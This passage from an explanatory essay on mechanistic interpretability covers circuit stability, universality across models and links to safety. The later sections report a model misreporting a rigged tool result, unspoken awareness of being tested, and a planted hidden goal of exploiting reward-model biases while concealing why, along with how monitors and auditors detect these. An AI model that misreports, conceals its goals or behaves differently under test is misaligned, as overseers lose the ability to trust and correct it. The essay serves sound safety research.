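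This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the wrong rankings. It is weaker evidence that they explain every wrong ranking, because the researchers tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and readers would need to know how often the same search could overturn a correct ranking. The researchers judged which circuit was better by its answers on new prompts, while still replacing outside signals, so some reversals may only reflect the difference between matching a model's probabilities and matching its top answer. They also concede that a circuit can give the right answers without using the model's mechanism.

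Switching to another score made little difference. Across the four tasks, divergence favoured the worse circuit in 18.0% of pairs, compared with 16.4% for logit difference and 17.6% for a similar score based on probabilities. A slightly higher faithfulness score is therefore a poor reason to prefer one circuit over another of the same size.

### One behaviour, many valid explanations

Even with better searches and scores, analysts might reach different answers. An explanation is non-identifiable if the available evidence fits several explanations equally well. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 by listing every possible explanation of toy models that compute simple true-or-false functions. They found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that matched each network. The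 number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

Such a list isn't feasible for larger models, but researchers can measure how much a circuit varies. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) first measured the effect of single edges in GPT-2 small. Across John-and-Mary sentences, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its average, so the same edge could matter a lot in one sentence and little in another. With EAP's faster estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

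They then repeated whole searches on prompts drawn at random from the original set, with some prompts appearing more than once and others not at all. Across three models and three tasks, the circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. This is compatible with Mahale's finding that the sample of prompts hardly matters, because Mahale measured changes in a broad statement about layers, which can stay the same while many individual edges change.

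Changing the settings reduced the index much further in some cases, to 0.09 and 0.07 for two tasks in a version of Llama-3.2-1B. The 0.07 comes from comparing a nine-edge circuit with a six-edge circuit that had one edge in common with it. This comparison is a weak example because every circuit in it disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. As in Mahale's grid, some of the least stable circuits were also too small to explain the behaviour.

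### Ways to make circuits more stable

The simplest remedy is to search several times and keep the edges that recur. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping edges that appear in a majority of at least three searches, or at least five for models with a billion or more parameters. In their experiments, combining searches this way raised accuracy by about five percentage points. It can take a lot of computing time, since their 75 circuits took about 736 GPU hours, or nearly ten hours each.

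Varying the pruning settings takes much less computation because the analyst generates the attribution graph only once. Parekh kept just the edges that remained under every setting. This shared circuit was about 40 times smaller than all the circuits combined, but it retained 81% of the graph's total influence in Gemma and 89% in Llama. Patching its nodes from one prompt into another moved the output towards the first prompt's answer nearly three times as far as patching random nodes did. So the circuits shared a stable core despite their differences, at least for short factual prompts in small models.

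Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a mathematical guarantee. They delete examples at random, run the search on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep a component only if the search selects it in a large enough share of the runs. If τ is the required share and p is the chance of deleting each example, the kept components provably stay the same, with 99.9% confidence, when someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples:

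r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For their image experiments, they used τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, which gives r = 1. Raising p to 0.9 would give r = 5 but leave only a tenth of the examples for the search.

On three language tasks in GPT-2 small, the certified circuits had 38% to 75% fewer edges than ordinary ones with the same accuracy. The certified circuit for the John-and-Mary task still had 12.9% of the model's edges, or about 4,200 by Mahale's count, which is far too many for a person to follow. The guarantee covers only changes to the examples, so two analysts who chose different ablations could get different certified circuits.

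Mahale proposes a check that does cover those choices. Anyone relying on a circuit as evidence would list every setting a competent analyst could defend, run the analysis with each one, and report what percentage support the same claim. A regulator might require at least 80% agreement. The John-and-Mary circuits reached 41%. The weak point is the list, because a company could leave out settings that don't support its claim, and a critic could add poor ones to make any claim look unstable.

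An independent reviewer would therefore have to check the list, and collaborative auditing could help. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* proposes guidelines that researchers revise together as evidence accumulates, and records of which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. If a method later proved unreliable, readers could find the claims that relied on it. The paper also warns against treating the guidelines as a checklist that proves a study correct. This warning matters because analysts can agree simply by following the same convention. If two analysts both use a misleading ablation, they may find the same wrong circuit.

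## Judge whether the mechanism carries over to other and larger models

Even if every competent analyst would find the same circuit, the finding describes only one trained network. Developers replace their models often, and if each new model solves the same problem in its own way, researchers will have to start again every time. If models tend to converge on the same solutions, which researchers call universality, researchers can use work on a small model to predict what they will find in a large one.

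### A network that adds on a circle

The field's most completely explained network only does modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero when they reach a limit called the modulus. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this network, a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons, to add with a modulus of 113. It saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers during training and learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

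They concluded that the network works in four steps:

1. It turns each number into a point on a circle. The number a becomes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. The frequency k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle.
2. It combines the points for a and b into the point for their sum, using identities such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb). A full turn leads back to the same place, so the network never has to subtract 113.
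3. It gives every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is right.
4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies.

For 100 + 30, the right answer is 130 − 113 = 17. The table shows the scores for this answer and two wrong ones at the five frequencies the network used, assuming each frequency counts equally.

| Frequency k | Score for 17 | Score for 18 | Score for 25 |
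|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

One frequency would not be enough. At k = 14, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, because it is eight places from the correct answer, 17, and 8 × 14 = 112, which is almost a full turn. Frequencies 35 and 52 give 25 a much lower score, so 17 has the highest total by a wide margin.

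The evidence for this account is unusually strong. In 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with one frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. The cosine scores in step 3 explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. When Nanda and colleagues removed any of the five frequencies from the logits, the network performed much worse. Removing everything else reduced its loss (the error that training tries to minimise) by 70%.

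The task is unusually easy to interpret because researchers can check every possible input and the network performs no other task. Training also helped, because weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the answers the network had memorised after it gradually built the general method. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never learned to generalise. Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks, and that even this analysis took a lot of manual work.

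### A second algorithm, or the same one

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change in architecture could produce what looked like a different algorithm. They used a modulus of 59 and compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention was fixed to read equally from both numbers. They used the name "clock" for the method that Nanda and colleagues had described and "pizza" for the new one.

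A pizza network takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°, so their midpoint is at 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which is 60° past a full turn, the position of 2. The method is called pizza because the midpoints lie inside the circle and the network must determine which slice each one is in.

This method can't distinguish the sums of opposite numbers, because their midpoint is always the centre of the circle. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles. Its accuracy was 32.8% with only one circle and 91.4% with three.

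Researchers can use the same weakness to tell the methods apart, because the score for the right answer should depend on how far apart the two numbers are in a pizza network but not in a clock network. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0, where the distance accounts for all the variation in the score, to 1, where it accounts for none. The result was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary transformer. When they varied the attention gradually between the two designs, networks switched from pizza to clock fairly abruptly, at a point that depended on their width.

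Many networks seemed to use neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. The cut-off for counting as a circle was strict, so some of the others may have had untidy circles, but in some networks the numbers lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Nanda and colleagues had tried other depths, random seeds and moduli and found broadly consistent results, so sensible checks can miss this kind of variety.

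Two later papers argue that the clock and the pizza are the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us recover a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Similarly, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, as k = 14 does with 17 and 25 in the table, and several frequencies together leave just one. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. This held for clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention, but not for a one-layer network without trainable vectors for the numbers, which used every available frequency.

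Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, examined the inputs to neurons in the original clock and pizza networks. For a given frequency, the inputs in both networks formed a flat disc, which is what adding two points on a circle produces, so even the clock network seemed to be using the pizza method. They compared the designs across 703 trained models by recording which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. On a measure of how much two sets of results differ, the clock and pizza designs were 0.024 apart, compared with 0.097 between the pizza design and a network without attention. They conclude that a true clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

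This is good evidence that the designs share an intermediate step. But Zhong and colleagues also measured a difference in the two networks' final outputs, and that difference remains even if both networks form a disc at the intermediate step. The networks are alike at the level of circles and frequencies, but they may still differ in how they get from the disc to an answer.

The dispute is a reason not to treat even a thorough explanation as final. Nanda and colleagues' ablations mostly tested which frequencies mattered and what form the output took, and the clock and pizza algorithms are largely the same in both respects. Less than three years later, other researchers had reinterpreted the step in between.

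Extending the explanation to other tasks has been harder still. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai and colleagues generalised it to other mathematical groups, including permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. Stander and colleagues then studied networks trained on permutations and found a different kind of circuit. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* opens with this contradiction. McCracken and colleagues think their account covers both kinds of task, but they haven't tested the many groups in between.

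### Circles in larger models

The general idea of adding on circles has carried over surprisingly well to two other models, though both were still trained on modular arithmetic. *Assign and Add* (2026) trained a model on a harder, multi-step arithmetic task and found a neuron that almost perfectly matched the theory for plain modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

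Llama-3.1-8B is a better test because it learned arithmetic as part of its training on ordinary text. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports Feucht and colleagues' finding that Llama also adds using several circles. It uses the same circles for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August.

However, Llama answers the August question by reusing circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. August is the eighth month, so the question amounts to the clock sum 8 + 6 = 2, and someone extrapolating from the toy model might expect a circle with twelve positions. Although the toy model was a good guide to the kind of representation a language model might use, it was a poor guide to the mechanism for this question.

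### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

Researchers can also start with a large model. In 2023, most circuit research used models the size of GPT-2 small. That year, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions with the letter A, B, C or D.

The ability depends on model size. The version with 70 billion parameters chose the right letter 68% of the time, while the 7-billion version did so 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would. The smaller model did slightly better, at 32%, when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead, so it could identify some answers but couldn't match them to letters. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that it was trained on too few multiple-choice questions and that the task isn't inherently hard for it. Either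 way, nobody could have found this circuit in the smaller model, because it couldn't reliably choose the right letter.

The usual methods worked at this scale. The researchers chose six subjects in which Chinchilla did well and measured how much each component directly raised the score of the right letter. Of the model's 5,200 attention heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive effect, and patching all 45 together recovered almost all of the model's performance. However, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller overall effects when patched, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation for this.

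The most interesting components were the "correct letter" heads, which read from the label of the right answer at the end of the prompt and copy it into the output. Where a head reads depends on how well the query vector at its own position matches the key vector at each earlier position. The researchers could compress these queries and keys into three dimensions without any loss of performance on ordinary questions. The compressed vectors seemed to represent an item's place in a list, so a query for "the third item" might match the key at C.

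If the heads used only an item's position in the list, replacing A, B, C and D with random letters should make no difference, because the third item would still be third. But position accounted for only part of what the heads did with random labels. They presumably also use something about the familiar letters themselves, though the researchers couldn't say what.

The study also explains only the last step, in which Chinchilla turns a chosen answer into a letter. It doesn't explain how the model determines which answer is right. The graph of a multiple-choice question in Claude 3.5 Haiku had the same gap two years later.

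The Chinchilla study is therefore good evidence that patching and related tools work on a much larger model, but it doesn't show that mechanisms carry over from small models to large ones, since the smaller versions couldn't do the task. People who say interpretability "scales" could mean either, so it helps to check which one a study has shown. Here, finding the important components scaled well, but working out what they represent did not go much better than it had in small models.

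### Heads that appear in many models

Induction heads are the best example of a mechanism that carries over. If a text has mentioned "Angela Merkel" and the word "Angela" appears again, an induction head reads from "Merkel" and raises its score as the next word. Four heads in the John-and-Mary circuit of GPT-2 small are induction heads. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) reports induction heads in the Pythia models too, and in most of these models they appeared soon after about 2 billion tokens of training. Olsson and colleagues had similarly found that induction heads emerge after roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens in models of all sizes.

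Another model can contain the same mechanism but rely on it less. Olsson and colleagues linked induction heads to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that later research found models rely less on induction heads for a task once they have memorised it in their weights. A small model and a large one could therefore both contain induction heads but do the same task in different ways.

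Tigges and colleagues also tested whether whole circuits carry over. They studied four tasks, including the John-and-Mary sentences and choosing a later year, in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's developers saved 154 versions of each model during training on 300 billion tokens, so the researchers could look for a circuit in each version and track how it developed.

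The name movers, which copy the right name in John-and-Mary sentences, emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, as each model learned the task or just before. Some heads that performed a function early in training later performed it weakly or not at all. But the overall algorithm stayed much the same throughout training and across model sizes, though larger models generally used more components.

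Some exceptions would have misled someone extrapolating from one model. In GPT-2 small, some heads lower the score of the right name. Similar heads in Pythia help with the task, because both names already have high scores by then and the heads lower the score of the one that occurs more often. Learning speed also didn't rise steadily with model size. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the John-and-Mary task fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it more like the model with 160 million.

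These results are encouraging, but all the models came from one family and had the same training data. The researchers also chose tasks that even small models could do and that others had already explained, which should make similar circuits easier to find. "The same algorithm" is also a loose standard. GPT-2 small departs from the simple three-step account of the John-and-Mary task when a second name repeats, and other models that fit the account may not depart from it in the same way.

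### What it means for two models to share a mechanism

In his essay *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* (2025), the cognitive scientist Sean Trott imagines a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 in a small Pythia model link adjectives to their nouns. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the same two heads to do this job if someone retrains the model from a different random seed. To apply to any other model, the claim has to be about something other than these head numbers.

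Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests five things that two models might share:

| Aspect | What would be similar |
|---|---|
| Function | What the heads do |
| Development | When in training they appear |
| Position | How deep in the network they are |
| Relations | Which other kinds of component they work with |
| Configuration | Where their weights lie in the space of possible weights |

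He thinks only function has to match, but that agreement on the others strengthens the case that two circuits are the same. Induction heads do well on the first four. He also suggests looking for mechanisms that directly help a model predict the next token, because training favors them in every language model. Mechanisms that people define in terms of their own concepts may not have this advantage.

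Trott tested the idea on heads that read from the previous token, using nine random seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The heads appeared at about the same time in all the models, after roughly 1,000 training steps (2 billion tokens). A single curve explained 95% of the variation in how strongly each model's best head read from the previous token during training. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more fully. The heads' location was much less predictable. In the smallest model, the strongest one could be in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed.

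Timing was therefore a better guide than position, at least for one of the simplest mechanisms a transformer can have. Trott measured where the heads read from but not the effect of removing them, so his results don't establish the one aspect he considers necessary. Nine seeds is also a fairly small sample. If a mechanism appears in all nine, a researcher can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 28% of further runs would lack it, since 0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05.

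Biderman and colleagues argue that most circuit research examines a single model, often at a single checkpoint (a saved version from its training). Researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small typically don't know whether GPT-2 medium has it, or whether it would appear again if the model were retrained with a different random seed. This is Biderman and colleagues' judgement, not a count, but it fits the studies of GPT-2 small in the previous sections. They also mention research in which chance differences between training runs produced different mechanisms, and different behaviour in unusual cases. This matters for safety because two models can pass the same tests and still behave differently in situations nobody tested.

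They recommend describing mechanisms at a level that stays the same from run to run. "Neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is probably too specific to be useful. But a description can also be so general that almost any network would fit it, which is a fair worry about some attempts to unify the clock and pizza algorithms.

Even if programs can find the circuits in each new model automatically, Trott argues that researchers would still need a way to describe how thousands of circuits resemble each other. Two automatic searches of the same model can also return different circuits, which would make it hard to tell whether two models differ.

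### Whether to study a toy or a real model

Researchers can study how a real language model does a narrow task, or they can train a small model to do only that task. Some interpretability researchers doubt that the first approach is any better, and a few prefer the second. They question, for instance, whether studying GPT-2 small on John-and-Mary sentences teaches us more than studying a toy model trained on those sentences.

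Their main reason is superposition. A real model probably has many circuits that share the same neurons, and a narrow set of prompts may leave most of them inactive. More varied prompts can activate those circuits and make the original explanation misleading. Researchers can study everything a toy model was trained on, so anything left unexplained shows up as an error. A toy model may reveal little about real models, but that limitation is obvious from the start. They also point out that sentences in exactly the John-and-Mary form are rare in ordinary text, so training does little to make a real model handle them well.

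Mentioning necklaces or keys in prompts had unexpected effects on GPT-2 small. These effects support the worry about narrow prompts, but researchers discovered them only because they were studying a real model. A toy model trained on the same templates would not have learned to associate necklaces with romance or to complete "the keys to the". If a deployed model behaves strangely on a small set of prompts, its developers will need an explanation of that model, which will probably have to take account of everything else it has learned.

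Critics of the field partly blame toy problems for its lack of useful results. Defenders reply that toy problems need little computing power, so more people can contribute. Toy problems can also isolate one difficulty at a time, and researchers can discard a method if it later fails on larger models. They are especially valuable for new methods that aren't yet good enough to justify a big investment.

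Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, take a position between these. One of their examples is grokking, the long delay between memorising and generalising that Nanda and colleagues studied. Researchers have tried and failed to find ordinary grokking in realistic settings, so explaining it for its own sake may be no more useful than solving a puzzle. Jeffares and van der Schaar still think such cases are good places to test broad theories of how networks learn. For instance, work on grokking suggested that a sudden jump in performance can hide steady progress, which encouraged people to look for better ways to measure it.

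Toy models are most useful when the right answer is already known, as in the positive controls that Quirke and Bayat Makou and colleagues ran. A method that fails such a test is unlikely to be reliable on a large model. Passing is much weaker evidence about how the method will do on a large model, because toy models leave out most of what makes large models hard to understand.

### How much support there is for extrapolating

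Readers can place a case study on the following scale, which runs from the weakest support to the strongest:

1. The mechanism appears in one trained model. This supports claims about that model and little else. The correct letter heads in Chinchilla are here.
2. It reappears when researchers retrain the same design from different random seeds. It probably isn't an accident of one run, but it may still depend on the design or the training data.
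3. It reappears at other sizes and at other points in training within one family, as the Pythia circuits do. It is then reasonable to expect the same types of component in models of similar size and design, though not in the same places.
4. It reappears in models with different designs and different training data. Adding on circles has reached this level as a general strategy, but the details vary from model to model.
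5. Researchers also have a good reason to expect it, and have used that reason to predict correctly what they would find in a model they hadn't yet examined. Induction heads come closest, because copying earlier patterns helps with predicting almost any text.

A large jump in model size weakens the case that a mechanism carries over at every level, most of all when the larger model can do something that none of the smaller ones could, because then there is no earlier mechanism to extrapolate from.

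## Judge whether the finding carries over to deception and other safety questions

Researchers have found induction heads in language models of many sizes, but nobody can tell from them whether a model would deceive someone. The fourth of the five links between a circuit and an estimate of alignment difficulty is that the finding, or at least the method behind it, carries over to behaviours that matter to safety.

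### How deception differs from grammar

In the sentence about John and Mary, everyone agrees that the answer is "Mary", so researchers can see when the model is right and measure what each component contributes. They have no such agreed answer for whether a model is being deceptive. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but Anthropic had rigged the tool to return 492. The model misreported the tool's result as 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions told it to report results accurately. This could be deception, a silent correction or a failure to read the tool's output, and the transcript alone isn't enough to tell which.

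Deception may also be rare. GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one in almost every sentence, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like. But if a model deceives someone in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of containing no deception, since 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

The circuit for names explains how the model predicts a single word. A deceptive plan could extend over thousands of words and many tool calls, but attribution graphs work poorly on prompts longer than about a hundred tokens.

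Finally, gaps in an explanation matter more when the question is whether a model has any mechanism for deceiving people. A circuit that reproduces 87% of a model's preference for the right name is a good account of a grammatical task, but an account with gaps that large could miss such a mechanism.

### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

Nanda used to think interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards, but in 2025 he argued that it will not reliably find deceptive AI.

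Nanda once accepted the argument that it would be much harder for a deceptive system to fake its internal processes than its answers. He still agrees that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but he objects that interpretability has equally serious ones, and that people who make this argument hold the two approaches to different standards.

Besides the errors of sparse autoencoders, Nanda points out that researchers have no independent record of what a model is doing to measure their progress against. He guesses that deception belongs to the part of a model that researchers can understand, not to its long tail of messy rules, but he can't be sure. The hardest problem is ruling deception out. Researchers who found none would still need to know how much of the model they had to understand before they could conclude it was absent, and Nanda doesn't know whether that is 90% or 99.99%. He is more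 hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but thinks we learn little from failing to do so.

His claim is limited to superintelligent systems and a very high standard, which he tentatively puts at a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doubts that behavioural methods can meet that standard either. He also says that his prediction is a very strong statement and that he isn't that confident in it, partly because he can't foresee what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

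Nanda still wants people to invest in interpretability. He thinks it can improve behavioural tests, for instance by letting researchers change a model's internal representation of whether it is being tested. Researchers can also use it to find possible explanations for strange behaviour, then check them in other ways. It can also serve as one of several monitors, even if it is no more accurate than the others, as long as it makes different mistakes.

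A second monitor is more useful when its mistakes differ from the first's. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are deceptive, and a monitor catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of the honest ones. It will flag 99 deceptive conversations and 9,999 honest ones. Checking the flagged conversations with a second, equally accurate monitor leaves 98 deceptive and about 100 honest ones if its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, but removes none if both monitors make the same mistakes.

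Nanda and Amodei disagree partly about what would count as success. Amodei wants a reliable scan, while Nanda would settle for evidence that other methods don't provide. A case study can support Nanda's hope while doing very little to support Amodei's.

### Detecting harmful intent

Harmful intent in a user's request is easier to study than deception by a model, because people can label the requests and score a detector against the labels. In 2025, Google DeepMind compared sparse autoencoders with simple probes at detecting harmful intent. The autoencoders did worse, and the comparison helped persuade DeepMind's interpretability team to change strategy.

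A probe has an advantage here because, unlike an autoencoder, it is trained on the labels. Even so, the result means that a well-labelled "harmful request" feature is weak evidence that anyone should build a monitor from it.

The comparison doesn't show that probes will solve deception, because probes need labelled examples and nobody has a large collection of real cases in which an advanced model deceived people for its own reasons. Researchers who don't know what to look for need a method that can suggest it.

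### Turning activations into text

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, produces a few paragraphs of ordinary text about each activation instead of a list of features that someone has to label.

The researchers train two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one, training minimises the average of:

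‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction. The finished autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. A perfect reconstruction would explain all of it, and always guessing the average activation would explain none.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote when asked to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This stage alone explained 30% to 40% of the variance, and the style of the summaries persisted through the later training. The researchers acknowledge that this stage introduces unknown biases. A description that reads like a train of thought isn't evidence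 that the model has one, because the researchers asked for descriptions of that kind.

The verbaliser also produces false claims about the text. Given the carrot rhyme from the Haiku study, it referred to earlier lines that weren't in the prompt, including "Wearing my white jacket". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims at a "substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about specific details. For example, the verbaliser might correctly identify a passage about Korean historical records but name a source the passage doesn't mention. True claims were also more likely than false ones to recur at neighbouring tokens.

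The researchers could measure these errors because they had the text to check against. They have nothing equivalent for checking claims about what a model believes or intends, which are the claims that matter for deception. They recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming anything important with another method.

The researchers did this for the rigged sum. The descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 had worked out 491 before it used the tool and then relied on that answer. References to deception appeared only at the token where the model misreported the result, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the conflict but hadn't planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the claim that the model worked out the answer early, because features for numbers ending in 91 were active while it read the question. The graph didn't test whether the model had planned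 to deceive.

The outcome was clearer in another case, where an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt contained an obvious cue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, so the evidence doesn't depend on trusting the verbaliser. This is a good example of the debugging Nanda had hoped for.

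### Awareness of being tested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for cases where Opus 4.6 recognised a test but didn't mention it. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, generated a description for each token, and had a language model judge whether any description showed awareness of being tested. One was enough to flag the whole transcript.

This method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, gives some of the individual rates, and the longer paper gives the figure for coding sessions inside the company.

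| Transcripts | Flagged as aware of a test |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems | 26% |
| A test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Coding sessions inside Anthropic | 4% |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | Under 1% |

The 4% is two sessions out of 50, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

Flagging a transcript on the strength of one description in 50 makes the rates sensitive to small errors. If each description had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, about 5% of transcripts would contain at least one. At 0.5%, about 22% would:

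1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

The low rate in real conversations suggests that false alarms aren't this common in ordinary use, but they could be more common in text that resembles a test. The method can also miss the model's awareness of being tested. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which Opus 4.6 openly mentioned a test, because the 50 tokens often didn't include the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the rates to compare evaluations, and don't treat 26% as the share of problems on which the model believes it is being tested.

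They checked the measure in two further ways. Rewriting prompts to make them more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in each of the 11 evaluations they tried. Adding a direction for test awareness to the model's activations raised the rate, and subtracting that direction lowered it.

The first check doesn't rule out that the verbaliser simply recognised the style of a benchmark, because it would then also flag fewer rewritten prompts. The second is stronger because the prompts stay the same while the activations change, so the verbaliser must be using the activations. But any tool that reads activations should mention tests more often after someone adds a direction for tests to them. Neither check shows that the model had drawn the conclusion itself before the verbaliser described it.

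### Whose knowledge the text contains

This problem affects every method that uses one language model to describe another. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested Patchscopes and LIT, two earlier methods that are not natural language autoencoders, on models with eight billion parameters. Patchscopes inserts an activation into an ordinary model's prompt, and LIT trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations.

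The first test used a standard benchmark that asks for facts such as a country's currency. An ordinary model that saw only the original text averaged 64% with Llama, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. Good scores on this benchmark therefore don't show that a verbaliser has learned anything from the activations beyond what was in the text.

Li and colleagues then invented people with fictional countries, foods and games, taught these facts only to the model under study, and confirmed that it had learned them. Both verbalisers scored zero on every question.

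The next two experiments are the most worrying. When the researchers taught the facts to both models, LIT's answers were right 24% of the time on average across six kinds of fact. When they taught the facts only to the verbaliser, LIT was right 27% of the time, although the model under study knew nothing about these people. Each kind of fact had at most ten possible answers, so a verbaliser that knew the options would get some right by luck. Even so, LIT did about as well whether or not the model under study knew the answer.

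The natural language autoencoder has some protection against this. Its descriptions have to help rebuild the activation, so an invented fact should get less reward than a true one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. Their verbaliser also starts as a copy of the model it describes, which gives it the right background knowledge but makes it harder to tell whether a statement came from the activation or from the verbaliser's memory.

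Editing the descriptions gives better evidence that they reflect something the model uses. In one experiment, a system prompt indicated that Opus 4.6 would earn a reward for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of one token, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model. It then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when they added a random vector. The edit never mentioned odd numbers, so it didn't simply push the model towards a particular word. However, the original behaviour was fragile and didn't appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

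### Games with a planted goal

In an auditing game, like the one Amodei describes, the researchers plant the hidden flaw or goal themselves, so they have the answer key that is otherwise missing and can score the auditors.

Lindsey and colleagues had found a feature for the biases of reward models in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that exploits those biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same version. The model's training data included documents about a fictional Oxford paper that lists 52 such biases, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal why. To win, an auditor had to find out that the model knew it was exploiting these biases, not just list its strange habits.

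The auditor was an AI agent that could talk to the model and use tools. Without access to the training data, it won 12% to 15% of the time with the natural language autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time without it, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

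This experiment is better evidence about safety than studies of how models rhyme or add, because the model was hiding something and the answer was known. But three features made it easier than a real audit.

The researchers chose a layer near the middle of the model because Lindsey and colleagues had already found the feature for reward-model biases there. The output of autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but never the underlying idea. The auditor didn't know the answer but used a layer chosen by people who did, an advantage nobody would have when auditing a new model.

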